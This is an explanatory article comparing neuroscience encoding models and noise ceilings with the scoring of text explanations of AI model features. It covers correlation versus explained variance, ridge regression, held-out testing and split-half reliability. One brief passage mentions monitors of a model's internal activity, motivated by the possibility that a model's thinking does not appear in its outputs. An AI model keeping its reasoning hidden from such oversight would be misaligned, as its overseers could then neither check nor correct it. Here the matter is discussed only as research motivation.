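# Noise ceilings and encoding models: what neuroscience can teach about judging explanations of AI features

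## What it means to explain part of a response

An encoding model is a statistical model that predicts brain activity from a description of what a person sees, hears or does. Neuroscientists use encoding models to find out what kinds of information different parts of the brain respond to. If a description of a story's meaning can be used to predict activity in a small patch of brain well, that patch probably carries information related to meaning. Researchers in AI interpretability, which studies the inner workings of AI models, do something similar. They write a short description of when some internal part of a model becomes active, and judge it by how well a reader, usually another AI model, can use it to predict that activity.

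The predictions are imperfect in both fields, so the researcher has to decide what an intermediate score means. A patch of brain that responds to the meaning of words may also respond to their sound or to how fast they come, and its measured activity also varies for reasons unrelated to the story. A description of meaning can therefore account for only part of the response. "Explaining" here means only that the predictions rise and fall with the measurements, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism.

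### Predicting a voxel's response to a story

Neurons are brain cells that signal to each other with brief electrical pulses. Encoding models began with electrical recordings of this activity, but covering the whole brain of a healthy volunteer requires a coarser method. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow neural activity by several seconds. The scanner divides the brain into small boxes, called voxels, and produces one number per voxel in each image.

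*A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models* (LeBel, Wagner and colleagues, 2023) used voxels 2.6 millimetres on a side. Each voxel covers about 18 cubic millimetres of tissue, so its response pools signals from very many neurons. Each of eight people listened to 27 stories from *The Moth*, a podcast of personal stories, for about six hours over five sessions. The scanner took one image every two seconds, during which a storyteller says about six words.

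To predict a voxel from the meaning of these stories, the researchers first transcribe every word and record when the storyteller spoke it. They replace each word with a list of 985 numbers, the stimulus properties, which reflect which other words it tends to appear near in English text. Words with related meanings therefore get similar lists. (Neuroscientists usually call these properties "features", but that word means something else in AI research.) The researchers then merge the lists of neighbouring words into one list per brain image and add time-shifted copies to allow for the delay in the blood response. Finally, they use regression to find a set of weights for the voxel. Each weight sets how much one stimulus property raises or lowers the predicted response, which is the weighted sum of the properties.

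A typical scan contains about 100,000 voxels (Dupré la Tour, Visconti di Oleggio Castello and Gallant, 2025, *The Voxelwise Encoding Model framework*), and each voxel gets its own weights. All voxels share the same list of stimulus properties, which expresses a hypothesis about what the brain might represent. Other hypotheses need other lists. LeBel and colleagues also supply a list with 44 entries for speech sounds and another with a single entry, the number of words spoken in each interval. They caution against treating one list as the only correct one for a voxel, since each voxel probably represents several kinds of information at once.

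### Predicting a feature's activation on text

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For example, a common tokenizer splits "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, and each layer revises that list using information from earlier tokens. The numbers for "bat" may at first reflect both the animal and the sports meaning, then lose the animal meaning if "baseball" came earlier in the text.

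A neuron in such a model is one of the intermediate numbers in this calculation. It counts as active on a token when its value is above zero. According to *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (Feldhus and Kopf, 2025), neurons are hard to explain mainly because a single neuron is often active on several seemingly unrelated kinds of input, so one short description does not fit it. For example, a well-known neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

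Researchers introduced sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to get around this. An SAE is a separate network trained to rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few features from a large set. Each feature is a direction in that activity, or a fixed combination of many of the model's internal numbers. Researchers hope that each feature stands for a single recognisable thing.

Researchers now disagree about whether this extra step is necessary. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, argues that the field misread its early evidence of tangled neurons, and estimates from a preliminary audit of the language model Qwen3-32B that roughly 90% of what was examined had one main job. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on the threshold for "one job". Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, add that neurons have a practical advantage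 because they need no extra training, while an SAE does. The choice matters little for scoring explanations, because a neuron and an SAE direction both yield one number per token. "Feature" will refer to both.

One feature, an example from work on scoring explanations by the non-profit AI research group EleutherAI, is active on the word "stop" when it follows "don't" or "won't". An explanation of this feature is a short text such as "the word 'stop' after a negation". *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata and colleagues, 2023) set up the standard way of producing and testing such texts. One language model, the explainer, receives passages with the feature's activation on each token and writes the explanation. Another, the simulator, receives only the explanation and a passage, and predicts the activation on each token. The researchers then compare the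 predicted activations with the real ones.

They did this for all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, an early language model, using GPT-4 to write the explanations. Just over 1,000 neurons, about one in 300, got an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

Newer tools describe all of a model's activity at a token in a paragraph of prose. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic sees a growing need for monitors that inspect a model's internal activity directly, because as models become more capable, more of their thinking may take place without appearing in their outputs or written reasoning. Anyone who monitors a model by turning its activity into text needs to know how much of the activity the text accounts for.

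### Correlation and explained variance

Two scores are in common use, in brain research and in AI research alike, and they can disagree badly about the same predictions. Write y for the measured values, p for the predicted ones, and put a bar over a letter for its average. The correlation is

r = Σ(y − ȳ)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(y − ȳ)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

It runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions and measurements rise and fall together. Doubling every prediction, or adding 100 to every prediction, leaves it unchanged. Explained variance is

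R² = 1 − Σ(y − p)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

R² is one minus the ratio of the predictions' total squared error to the total squared error from always guessing the average. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions that do only as well as that guess. For worse predictions it is negative, with no lower limit.

Suppose the "stop" feature has activations of 0, 0, 0 and 10 on the four words "please", "stop", "don't", "stop", each treated as one token. A simulator with a good explanation predicts 0, 0, 0 and 5, so it picks out the right token but gets the size wrong. The correlation is 1, because each prediction is half the actual activation. R² is lower because it counts the error in size. The average activation is 2.5, so the squared distances from the average add up to 6.25 + 6.25 + 6.25 + 56.25 = 75. The only prediction error is 5, on the last token, and its square is 25. R² is therefore 1 −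 25/75, or about 0.67.

Other predictions for the same four tokens pull the scores further apart:

| Predicted activations | r | r² | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 5 | 1 | 1 | 0.67 |
| 0, 0, 0, 25 | 1 | 1 | −2 |
| 0, 10, 0, 10 | 0.58 | 0.33 | −0.33 |
| 2.5, 2.5, 2.5, 2.5 | undefined | undefined | 0 |

A simulator might produce the predictions 0, 10, 0, 10 from the overly broad explanation "the word 'stop'". These predictions do worse than guessing the average. Halving them to 0, 5, 0, 5, the best that any rescaling and shifting can achieve, reduces the sum of squared errors from 100 to 50 and raises R² to 1 − 50/75 = 0.33, the same as r². In general, r² is the R² that the predictions would reach after the best rescaling and shifting, so R² can never be higher than r² on the same data.

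The appropriate score depends on what the predictions are for. If the aim is to learn which words a feature responds to, the size of the predicted activation hardly matters, so r is a fair summary. If someone wants to flag every activation above 8, predictions that never exceed 5 are useless, however high r is. Papers also report r and R² side by side as if they were on the same scale. According to Feldhus and Kopf, the threshold of 0.8 that Bills and colleagues used is a correlation, and its square is 0.64. An explanation that just meets this threshold therefore leaves more than a third of the variance unexplained, even after the best linear rescaling of its predictions.

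R² can also be computed for a list of numbers by adding up the squared errors over all the entries. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) scores its tool this way. One language model describes the internal activity at a token in words, another tries to rebuild the activity from the words alone, and the rebuilt version reaches an R² of 0.6 to 0.8. The descriptions can still contain false claims. For a text about a historical dynasty, the tool might name a king whom the text never mentions. A prediction score applies to an explanation as a whole, so a high score does not show that each claim in it is true.

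### Scores from held-out data

All of these numbers mean little if they are computed on the data used to fit the predictions. If the brain study's 985 stimulus properties are copied at four delays, each voxel has 3,940 weights. The 26 stories available for fitting last about 320 minutes, which gives roughly 9,600 images. If a voxel's response were pure noise, unrelated to the stories, an ordinary regression would still reach an average R² of about 3,940/9,600, or 0.41, on the data used for fitting. On a new story, the same weights would do worse than guessing the average response.

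Statisticians call this overfitting. Dupré la Tour and colleagues reduce it with ridge regression, a method that penalises large weights, but they still insist on a separate test set. LeBel and colleagues set aside one story for testing.

A sentence explaining an AI feature can overfit too, even though writing it doesn't involve fitting thousands of weights. The explainer sees a limited number of passages, and if "don't stop" happens to occur in all of them and "won't stop" in none, then "the word 'stop' after 'don't'" explains those passages perfectly. Only fresh text can show that this explanation is too narrow, so it has to be scored on passages the explainer did not see.

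A good score on held-out data may not carry over to other kinds of material, because held-out data usually resembles the data used to fit the model. The *Moth* stories are mostly about personal experiences and contain no dialogue, so a good score on the test story is weak evidence about how a voxel responds to an argument between two people. OpenAI similarly warns, in its summary of the work Bills and colleagues did there, that a high-scoring explanation of an AI neuron may fail on unfamiliar kinds of text because it only describes a correlation.

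### How the two tasks line up

| Brain study | AI study |
|---|---|
| Story (the stimulus) | Passage of text |
| Voxel | Feature |
| Response in each image | Activation on each token |
| Stimulus properties | Explanation |
| Weights fitted to the voxel | Simulator |
| Story kept out of the fitting | Text the explainer did not see |
| Repeated trials | Apparently nothing |

The weights and the simulator correspond only loosely. Both turn a description into a predicted number, but they differ in where the information about the individual voxel or feature comes from. In the brain study, the 985 stimulus properties are the same for every voxel, and everything specific to one voxel is in its weights, including the right scale. In the AI study, the simulator is the same for every feature and receives no activations from the one under test, so everything specific to that feature has to come from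 the explanation. This gives the simulator little basis for guessing the scale, which is one reason correlation is the natural score for it. It also means that the score depends partly on the simulator's own abilities. Feldhus and Kopf regard this as a key limitation of the method, because a high score might reflect a good description or just a simulator that is good at spotting patterns.

The last row of the table shows another kind of difference. LeBel and colleagues played their test story to each listener five times, once per session. *The human language processing system straightens natural speech* (2026) uses recordings in which people heard the same story between four and ten times, and averages the responses. Researchers repeat stories because a voxel never responds in quite the same way twice. The scanner adds noise, the listener breathes and moves, and attention drifts. An encoding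 model predicts the same response each time a story is played, so it cannot match the part of the response that changes between playings. Repeats let researchers estimate how large that part is, and from it the noise ceiling, which is the best score any model of the stimulus could reach.

A language model computes its activations through a fixed series of multiplications and other simple operations. If we run the same passage through the same model twice, the feature has the same activation on each token both times, apart from tiny rounding differences. There is therefore no trial noise to estimate, and no obvious reason to repeat the measurement.

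An R² of 0.1 for a voxel may be close to the highest score that noise allows. For an AI feature, which has no noise, the same score would mean that the explanation missed nine tenths of what it could have predicted, but only if a score of 1 was achievable. A one-sentence explanation and a simulator that makes its own mistakes may put that score out of reach. It is still an open question whether something in the procedure limits the score for a feature as noise does for a voxel.

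## Predicting brain responses from descriptions of meaning

In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) played more than two hours of *Moth* stories to seven people and predicted each voxel's response from the meanings of the words. The 985 stimulus properties described above come from this experiment. Later encoding models of language have kept most of its procedure.

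Earlier experiments on meaning compared a handful of conditions, such as concrete and abstract words, so they could only find areas that distinguish those conditions. A story touches on many subjects within ten minutes, so researchers can use the same recordings to test hypotheses that nobody had in mind during the scans, as most of the studies below do. The drawback is that many things vary at once in a natural story. For example, a passage about a funeral is probably also slower and sadder than one about a car chase.

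### From a story to a table of numbers

Huth and colleagues described each word by how often it appears within 15 words of each of 985 common words, such as "above", "worry" and "mother". They counted these appearances in about 1.5 billion words of books, Wikipedia pages and Reddit comments, then rescaled the counts to get 985 properties for each word. The property lists for "month" and "week" correlate at 0.74, and those for "month" and "tall" at −0.22.

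The researchers added 41 properties for sound and pace: the number of words, the total number of speech sounds, and a count for each of 39 speech sounds. Without these, the weights for meaning might have reflected brain responses to how fast the storyteller was talking. After fitting the model, they discarded the weights for these 41 properties.

To allow for the delayed blood response, Huth and colleagues shifted each property by 2, 4, 6 and 8 seconds and gave each copy its own weight. If the weights for one property are 0.1, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, a brief burst of that property raises the predicted response most after four seconds. As Gallant Lab's *Overview of the Voxelwise Encoding Model (VEM) framework* explains, this gives each voxel its own response curve, so researchers don't have to assume one shape for the whole brain. The same steps work for films, where the properties might be the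 amount of motion in each part of the screen or the kinds of objects in the scene.

### Ridge regression

With 1,026 properties and four delays, Huth and colleagues had 4,104 weights to find for each voxel. They had only 3,737 images to find them with, so ordinary regression would have overfitted badly. Ridge regression instead looks for the weights w that make this sum as small as possible:

Σₜ (yₜ − Σⱼ wⱼxₜⱼ)² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ²

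Here yₜ is the voxel's response in image t, and xₜⱼ is the value of property j for that image, with each delayed copy counted as a separate property. The first term is the squared prediction error. The second is a penalty that grows with the size of the weights, and λ sets its strength. Setting λ to zero gives ordinary regression, and a very large λ brings all the weights close to zero. The solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X has one row per image and one column per property, and I is the identity matrix.

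With a single property, the formula becomes w = Σxy / (Σx² + λ). If Σxy = 30 and Σx² = 100, ordinary regression gives a weight of 0.3, and ridge regression with λ = 50 gives 30/150, or 0.2. For a property that hardly varies in the stories, with Σxy = 3 and Σx² = 10, ordinary regression again gives 0.3, but ridge regression with the same λ gives 3/60, or 0.05. The penalty shrinks a weight more when the data contain less evidence for it.

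Huth and colleagues first put all properties on the same scale, which stops ridge regression from favoring single properties that vary more, but it can still favor some combinations of properties over others. If mentions of fingers and mentions of texture nearly always occur together, few images have one without the other, and ridge regression makes their weights more similar. This usually improves prediction, but makes it hard to tell from the weights which of the two matters.

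To choose λ, the researchers repeatedly hid 800 images, fitted the weights on the rest with each of 20 candidate values, and checked which value predicted the hidden images best. They hid the images in blocks of 40 in a row because neighbouring images are so alike that a single hidden one would hardly count as new data. They used one value, 183.3, for every voxel in every listener, which kept the weights comparable. When a model combines several lists of properties, a variant called banded ridge regression gives each list its own λ, so that a short, informative list avoids the heavy penalty that a long, noisy one needs.

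The test used a ten-minute story that was not in the fitting data. Each listener heard it twice, and the score was the correlation between the predictions and the average of the two responses. The predictions correlated with the responses in large parts of the temporal, parietal and prefrontal cortex.

To find out what the voxels responded to, the researchers then looked for patterns in the weights that the listeners shared, and found about four. Along the strongest one, voxels range from those that respond more to social, emotional and violent words to those that respond more to words about touch, places and numbers. To name these categories, the researchers used an algorithm to sort words into 12 clusters, then inspected each cluster and gave it a label such as "tactile" or "communal". The correlation on the test story measures how well the 985 properties and their weights predict responses,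 and nobody used the labels to make predictions.

### Human ratings, word counts and activations

The easiest way to get readable properties is to ask people. *SCRIBE* (Kolling, Moussa and colleagues, 2026) starts from a list of 65 properties, such as colour, movement and pleasantness, that the neuroscientist Jeffrey Binder and colleagues published in 2016. Volunteers had rated how strongly each property applies to 535 English words, from 0 to 6. Such ratings are slow to collect and give a word the same value in every sentence, although "knife" is more unpleasant in a sentence about an injury than in one about chopping vegetables. Word counts like those of Huth and colleagues cover any vocabulary, but they also ignore context, and "how often this word occurs near 'mother'" is a weak explanation.

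Language models solve the problem of context. A researcher feeds the transcript to the model, records the internal numbers, or activations, at one layer as each word arrives, and uses them as the stimulus properties. The rest of the procedure stays the same. Activations predict brain responses so well that some neuroscientists took it as a sign that the brain may also learn to predict the next word, as language models do. *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?* (Antonello and Huth, 2024) casts doubt on this. The activations that best predicted upcoming words predicted brain responses less well than other activations from the same model. Antonello and Huth think activations predict brain responses because they capture a wide variety of facts about language.

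That breadth also makes the fitted model hard to interpret. A neuroscientist can't make sense of a large weight on the 1,203rd number in layer 24, and the numbers mix meaning with grammar and much else. Microsoft's *automated brain explanations*, a short account of the work behind the next method, gives this as the reason the researchers looked for an alternative.

### Properties as yes-or-no questions

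Benara, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Crafting Interpretable Embeddings by Asking LLMs Questions*, made each property a question, such as "Does the input mention time?". A language model answers it for every run of ten words in the story, with 1 for yes and 0 for no. The goal is the set of questions Q for which ridge regression works best:

min over Q of [ min over w of Σₜ (yₜ − w·v(t))² + λ Σⱼ wⱼ² ]

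where v(t) is the list of answers to the questions in Q at time t. The inner part is ridge regression. The outer part ranges over every set of questions one could write in English, which no algorithm can search, so the researchers asked GPT-4 for candidates. Some prompts told it to draw on its knowledge of neuroscience, others to summarise examples from the stories. They ended up with 674 questions.

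The brain data came from three people who had each listened to more than 20 hours of stories, with two more stories used for testing. The correlation between predicted and measured responses averaged 0.116 across voxels. Benara and colleagues report that this was 26% higher than with the 985 word counts, 5% higher than with activations from BERT, an older language model, and 7% lower than with the best activations from Meta's LLaMA models. Most of the questions were unnecessary. For one listener, 29 of them gave a correlation of 0.122, compared with 0.118 for all the word counts.

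In *Evaluating scientific theories as predictive models in language neuroscience*, Singh, Antonello and colleagues (2025) treated each question as a small theory about the brain. They began with 606 questions and kept 35, using a method that repeatedly selects questions during fitting and keeps those that are consistently useful. Most of the 35 concern touch, visual space, numbers, planning, communication, or beliefs and values. Besides the three listeners with 20 hours of data, they tested five people with five hours each, whose data they had not used to choose the questions.

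On the three original listeners, the 35 questions reached an average correlation of 0.097, which was 13.9% better than the word counts. The drop from 0.116 in the 2024 paper doesn't show that the shorter list is worse, because the word counts also scored lower this time. Across all eight people, the questions beat LLaMA activations by 12.0% with all the training data and by 43% with only five stories (about 75 minutes). For a voxel with a correlation of 0.097, the questions account for less than 1% of the variance (r² < 0.01). However, many voxels have little to do with language, and how much of their response anyone could have predicted has to be measured separately.

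The model has only 35 questions, so a person can look at every weight. Voxels with high weights for "Does the input mention a specific location?" lie in three areas already known to respond to places. For 27 of the questions, Singh and colleagues found a matching keyword in Neurosynth, an automated summary of the brain-imaging literature. The question's map correlated positively with the keyword's map in 26 of the 27 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.17. Maps from different listeners correlated at 0.30 on average. The researchers also ran follow-up scans with stories written to test each question.

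The claim that 35 questions beat a language model's activations is weaker than it looks from the percentages. In a public review of the paper (*Open reviews*, 2026), Nastase praises the work and would accept that the questions do about as well as the activations and are easier to interpret. But the questions' advantage is not consistent across the three original listeners. The activations clearly do better for one, and the questions lose their lead for another when the models are compared on all voxels.

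That second reversal comes from a shortcut in which Singh and colleagues fitted their models to 100 summary patterns of brain activity, then converted the predictions back to voxels. If 100 patterns leave out much of the variety among voxels, the shortcut may favour a short list of properties. They also gave the language model only ten words of context, to match the questions, which Nastase considers a handicap.

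The 43% figure also has problems. Singh and colleagues appear to have chosen the 35 questions with the full training data and then refitted only the weights on five stories, so the "small-data" model had already benefited from the large dataset. Nastase would like to see a comparison with a model that uses 35 numbers selected from the activations in the same way. If that model did equally well, the gain would come from having few properties, whether or not people can interpret them. The absolute gain is also tiny, from roughly 0.015 to 0.025 by Nastase's reading of the graph. With correlations this small, slight differences can change the percentage considerably. One table in the 2024 paper has averages of 0.114 for the questions and 0.097 for the word counts, a gain of 18%, while the main text reports 26%.

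Other data also suggest that the questions match language model activations at best. Singh and colleagues tested their questions on recordings from electrodes in nine patients' brains. The questions roughly matched GPT-2 XL activations when combined with properties of the sound, but Nastase points out that they were among the weakest models on their own. Kolling and colleagues had language models rate each word in its context on the 65 properties from Binder's list. Across the whole brain, these ratings predicted about as well as the 35 questions, and LLaMA activations predicted better than the ratings. It seems safest to say that a few dozen readable properties come surprisingly close to thousands of unreadable ones at predicting fMRI responses.

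### SAE features as stimulus properties

Questions are readable because people or GPT-4 wrote them in words, so the list can't include a property that neither proposed. In *Interpreting Brain Responses to Language with Sparse Features from Language Models*, Lepori, Kay and Tuckute (2026) instead used a language model's SAE features as the stimulus properties and interpreted them afterwards by looking at the texts that activate each one most.

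Eight people had listened to 200 varied sentences, three times each, in an especially strong scanner. Lepori and colleagues averaged the three responses to each sentence and kept only voxels with a reliable signal. They ran the sentences through Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and averaged each SAE feature over the tokens of a sentence. They always included surprisal as an extra property, which serves as a measure of how hard a sentence is to process. It is high when the sentence contains words to which the language model assigned low probability.

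The larger of their two SAEs has 32,000 features, far too many to fit reliably with 200 sentences. The researchers first used LASSO, which is like ridge regression but penalizes the absolute size of the weights, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, and sets most of them to exactly zero. They then refitted the remaining features with ridge regression. Both steps used only the training sentences, so the test sentences did not influence the choice of features.

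On average, 18 features per voxel remained. With this larger SAE, predictions were nearly as accurate as with the original 2,304 activations. The other, more conventional SAE gave somewhat less accurate predictions. In voxels from the brain's language areas, the features also predicted responses better than the 985 word counts and the list of 29 questions. In vision, however, *Prototypes of the Mind* (2026) reports better predictions from a method that splits images into recognisable components than from an SAE trained on an image model.

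The weights differed between groups of voxels. Earlier work on the same brain data had found some voxels that respond to difficult sentences and others that respond to abstract ones. For the first group, the features added nothing significant beyond surprisal. Of the 160 "abstract" voxels, 156 had a negative weight on a feature for scenery and 144 had a positive weight on one for emotions and relationships. This is more a check on the method than new evidence about the brain, since both interpretations rest on the same scans.

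Some voxels responded reliably but fit neither description, and most of these remained unexplained. However, one cluster of 32 voxels shared ten features to do with people, such as relationships, pronouns and public figures. Lepori and colleagues then searched 1,490 further voxels for the same ten features with the same signs, ignoring their location in the brain. They found enough matches to analyse in five of the eight people. Of the 178 matching voxels in those five, 143 lay in an area that earlier studies link to thinking about other people's minds, compared with only 20 of the 86 voxels that the ten features predicted well but with different signs.

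The larger SAE also orders its features from general to specific. The first 128 must roughly reconstruct the activity by themselves, and later ones add detail. Those 128 predicted the language areas better than all the others combined, which number more than 30,000. Lepori and colleagues conclude that language areas respond to broad properties of a sentence, but acknowledge that a voxel pools hundreds of thousands of neurons, so fine distinctions may average out.

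Such weights have to be interpreted carefully. Two of the most frequently selected features activate on the first token of a text, so their average over a sentence is higher when the sentence has fewer tokens. All the sentences had the same number of words, so a high token count means that the tokenizer had to split rare words. The two features therefore indicate how common a sentence's words are, not what the sentence is about.

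The researchers also repeated the selection on two separate halves of the sentences. Across all voxels, 11 of the 15 most common features were the same in both halves. For single voxels, the overlap between the two lists (shared features as a fraction of all features on either list) was only 0.24 in one group and 0.19 in the other. For two lists of 18, an overlap of 0.24 means about seven shared features. That is far more than chance would produce with 32,000 features to choose from, and 100 sentences is very little data. Still, a statement about what a whole group of voxels responds to is better supported than the list for any one of them.

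### Fitted weights and fixed claims

An encoding model with 35 questions at four delays has 140 weights to fit for each voxel. An explanation of an AI feature, such as "the word 'stop' after a negation", has no weights, and nobody adjusts anything after writing it to make its predictions match the data.

Fitting even one weight changes what a score means. Suppose a researcher believes that a voxel responds to mentions of places, but its response actually drops at each mention. Predicting a high response at each mention might give a correlation of −0.3, and the claim would fail. Regression on the same property would find a negative weight and reach +0.3 on a new story. The positive score correctly shows that mentions of places help predict the voxel's response, but this is a much weaker claim than the researcher's original one.

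Fitting can add up many weak influences that no short sentence would cover, and it tolerates errors in how the properties are measured. Benara and colleagues trained a small model to imitate the answers to their 674 questions. It gave the same answer 88.5% of the time, and the average correlation of the brain predictions fell only from 0.114 to 0.111. Each prediction draws on many questions and many stretches of text, so single errors matter little. An explanation of an AI feature lacks this protection, because any mistake the simulator makes in interpreting the sentence directly affects the predicted activations.

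The same tolerance lets a model succeed for the wrong reason. Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, had an AI agent write stimulus properties as computer code and revise them based on how well they predicted one person's responses to stories. The scores rose slowly for a long time, then jumped from 0.067 to 0.104 in a single step. The new properties recorded only how far into the story each word came, and nothing about meaning. By themselves they scored about 0.090, compared with 0.079 for GPT-2 XL activations.

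The cause was that average activity starts unusually high in each scan and ends unusually low, whatever the story is about. Properties that drift over the course of a story can pick this up. Mehta and colleagues noticed because they could read the code. If the properties had been activations, the same gain could have been mistaken for a better account of language. A fixed explanation would have had to include "active at the beginning of a recording" to get that score, and any reader would have seen the problem.

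Even when the properties are real and well measured, accurate predictions give no reason to prefer one set of properties over a rotated version of it. Nastase notes that the rotation doesn't change the predictions at all. Take two properties, a for places and b for people, and a voxel with weights 1 and 0. If we replace the properties with (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, the weights become about 0.71 and 0.71, and every prediction stays the same. The ridge penalty also stays the same, since the squared weights still sum to 1. The voxel responds to places and ignores people in the first version, but responds equally to "places or people" and "places more than people" in the second. People prefer the first because it is easier to put into words, and Nastase doubts that the properties people find natural have any special standing in the brain.

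A short text can still convey what the properties are. In another experiment, Mehta and colleagues had an AI agent write code that computes 9,996 properties of images. A fresh agent wrote a new version from only a 185-word summary, and the prediction score for visual areas fell from 0.488 to 0.451. But the researchers fitted new weights for every voxel with both versions, so the summary had to convey only the properties, which are the same for all voxels.

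Lepori and colleagues also ran a test that falls between free fitting and a fixed claim. They picked features and their signs on one voxel, then used those to predict another voxel, fitting only the sizes of the weights. In the language areas, the normalised score averaged 0.61 when both voxels came from the same person and 0.49 when they came from different people. This test can fail in a way that free fitting cannot, because it can't reverse a feature's wrong sign to improve the prediction.

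For AI features, the correlation score already does a mild form of this. It ignores scale and offset, which is like fitting one positive weight and one constant to the simulator's predictions, but an explanation that gets the direction wrong still scores below zero. Researchers could go further and fit a separate weight to each of several explanations of the same feature. The score would probably rise, but they would then have to explain the weights as well.

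## Estimating how much of a brain response could be predicted

A correlation such as the average of 0.116 that Benara and colleagues reported means little on its own. *Measuring the Performance of Neural Models* (Schoppe, Harper and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a correlation of 0.5, which could come from an excellent model of a noisy recording or a poor model of a clean one. Researchers can distinguish the two cases by estimating the noise ceiling from repeated playings of the same story.

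### The score of a perfect model

Suppose that a voxel's response to a story is the sum of a signal, which is the same every time the story is played, and noise, which varies between playings and is unrelated to the signal. If the signal has variance S over the course of the story and the noise has variance N, the response in a single trial (one playing) has variance S + N.

Averaging n trials leaves the signal as it was, but the noise partly cancels out and its variance falls to N/n. The best that any model of the story can do is to predict the signal exactly, in which case its only errors are the leftover noise. The noise ceiling in R² is therefore

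1 − (N/n) / (S + N/n) = S / (S + N/n)

For the ceiling in r, we need the covariance between the signal and the average response. This is just S, because the noise is unrelated to the signal. Dividing by the two standard deviations gives

S / √[S × (S + N/n)] = √[S / (S + N/n)]

which is the square root of the ceiling in R². A blog post, *Estimating noise ceilings for the Pearson correlation coefficient*, proves that no other prediction can reach a higher correlation. The proof rests on the fact that the covariance between a prediction and the signal can't exceed the product of their standard deviations. The two are equal only if the prediction is a copy of the signal, give or take a positive rescaling and a shift.

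Take a voxel with S = 0.3 and N = 0.7, so that 30% of the variance in a single trial is signal. Averaging more trials raises the ceiling:

| Trials averaged | Ceiling in R² | Ceiling in r |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.46 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

Suppose that an encoding model's predictions correlate at 0.6 with the average of ten trials. After the best rescaling, they account for 0.6², or 0.36, of the variance in that average. Since at most 0.81 could be predicted, the model explains 0.36/0.81 = 0.44 of the explainable variance. Dividing the correlations instead gives a normalised score of 0.6/0.90 = 0.67. This score is also correct, but it must be squared to give the share of explainable variance, 0.44.

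The normalised correlation of 0.67 is also the correlation the predictions would have with the signal itself, if averaging enough trials removed all the noise. It doesn't depend on how many trials the researchers averaged. With a single trial, the same predictions would have a correlation of about 0.37 and the ceiling would be 0.55, so the ratio would still be 0.67.

Researchers can also divide R² itself by the ceiling, which gives a measure called "signal power explained". Like R², it has no lower limit. Schoppe and colleagues tested it on models of neurons in the auditory cortex of anaesthetised ferrets that heard natural sounds. In one group of 77 neurons it averaged 15%, and setting the negative values to zero raised the average to over 19%. Some neurons had clearly negative values even though, by the squared normalised correlation, the model captured 20 to 30% of their explainable variance.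 Schoppe and colleagues prefer the normalised correlation for this reason. They regard errors of scale as trivial, since multiplying the predictions by a constant removes them.

### Two estimators

Nobody can observe S and N separately, so researchers have to estimate them from repeated trials. The across-trial variance method does this directly. For the example voxel it has four steps:

1. At each time point, compute the variance of the ten responses around their average (dividing by nine, not ten), then average these variances over the story. The signal is the same in all ten trials, so only noise contributes, and the result is N = 0.7.
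2. Compute the variance of the average response over the story, which is 0.37.
3. Subtract the noise that remains in the average, 0.7/10 = 0.07. This leaves S = 0.30.
4. Divide 0.30 by 0.37 to get the ceiling in R², 0.81, and take the square root to get the ceiling in r, 0.90.

Schoppe and colleagues use an equivalent formula that skips the first step. The signal variance is n times the variance of the average response, minus the average variance of a single trial, all divided by n − 1. Here that gives (10 × 0.37 − 1)/9 = 0.30, as before.

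In Gallant Lab's *Compute the explainable variance*, a tutorial with real data, one volunteer's brain responses to ten repeats of the same film material yield estimates for 84,038 voxels. The share of signal in a single trial ranges from −0.05 to 0.71 and is low in most voxels, as one would expect for parts of the brain that don't respond to films. These are not yet ceilings for the average of the ten trials. For the best voxel, that ceiling would be about 0.96 in R². (Anyone copying the formula printed in the tutorial should know that its noise term is too large by a factor of n. The reported values must come from the correct version, because the printed one would make typical voxels strongly negative.)

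A true variance can't be negative. The estimate of −0.05 is negative because the method subtracts one uncertain number from another, and in a voxel with almost no signal the result falls below zero about half the time. Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero.

The other common method starts by splitting the ten trials into two halves, averaging the five responses in each half, and correlating the two averages. Each average has variance 0.3 + 0.7/5 = 0.44. The noise in one half is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the covariance of the two averages is the signal variance, 0.3. Their correlation, called the split-half reliability, is therefore 0.3/0.44, or about 0.68.

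This is too low for the full data, because each half contains only five trials. The correction comes from the psychologists Charles Spearman and William Brown, who in 1910 each published on how the reliability of a mental test grows with the number of questions. Write ρ for the split-half reliability. In terms of signal and noise,

ρ = S / (S + 2N/n), so N/(nS) = (1 − ρ) / 2ρ

and putting this into the formula for the ceiling gives

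S / (S + N/n) = 2ρ / (1 + ρ)

In the example, 2 × 0.68/1.68 = 0.81, as before. For k times as many trials, the general Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of kρ/(1 + (k − 1)ρ). A single trial has a reliability of 0.3, so ten trials have a reliability of 10 × 0.3/(1 + 9 × 0.3) = 0.81.

With real data, different splits give slightly different answers, so researchers average over many splits. Twenty trials can be halved in 92,378 ways, which is one reason Schoppe and colleagues recommend the direct formula. *Methods for computing the maximum performance of computational models of fMRI responses* (Lage-Castellanos, Valente and colleagues, 2019) derives such a formula for fMRI and compares it with a third method, which simulates many noisy copies of the signal. The two gave the same ceilings, but the formula took 0.00007 seconds per voxel and the simulation took 0.06. At those speeds, 100,000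 voxels would take seven seconds with the formula and an hour and 40 minutes with the simulation.

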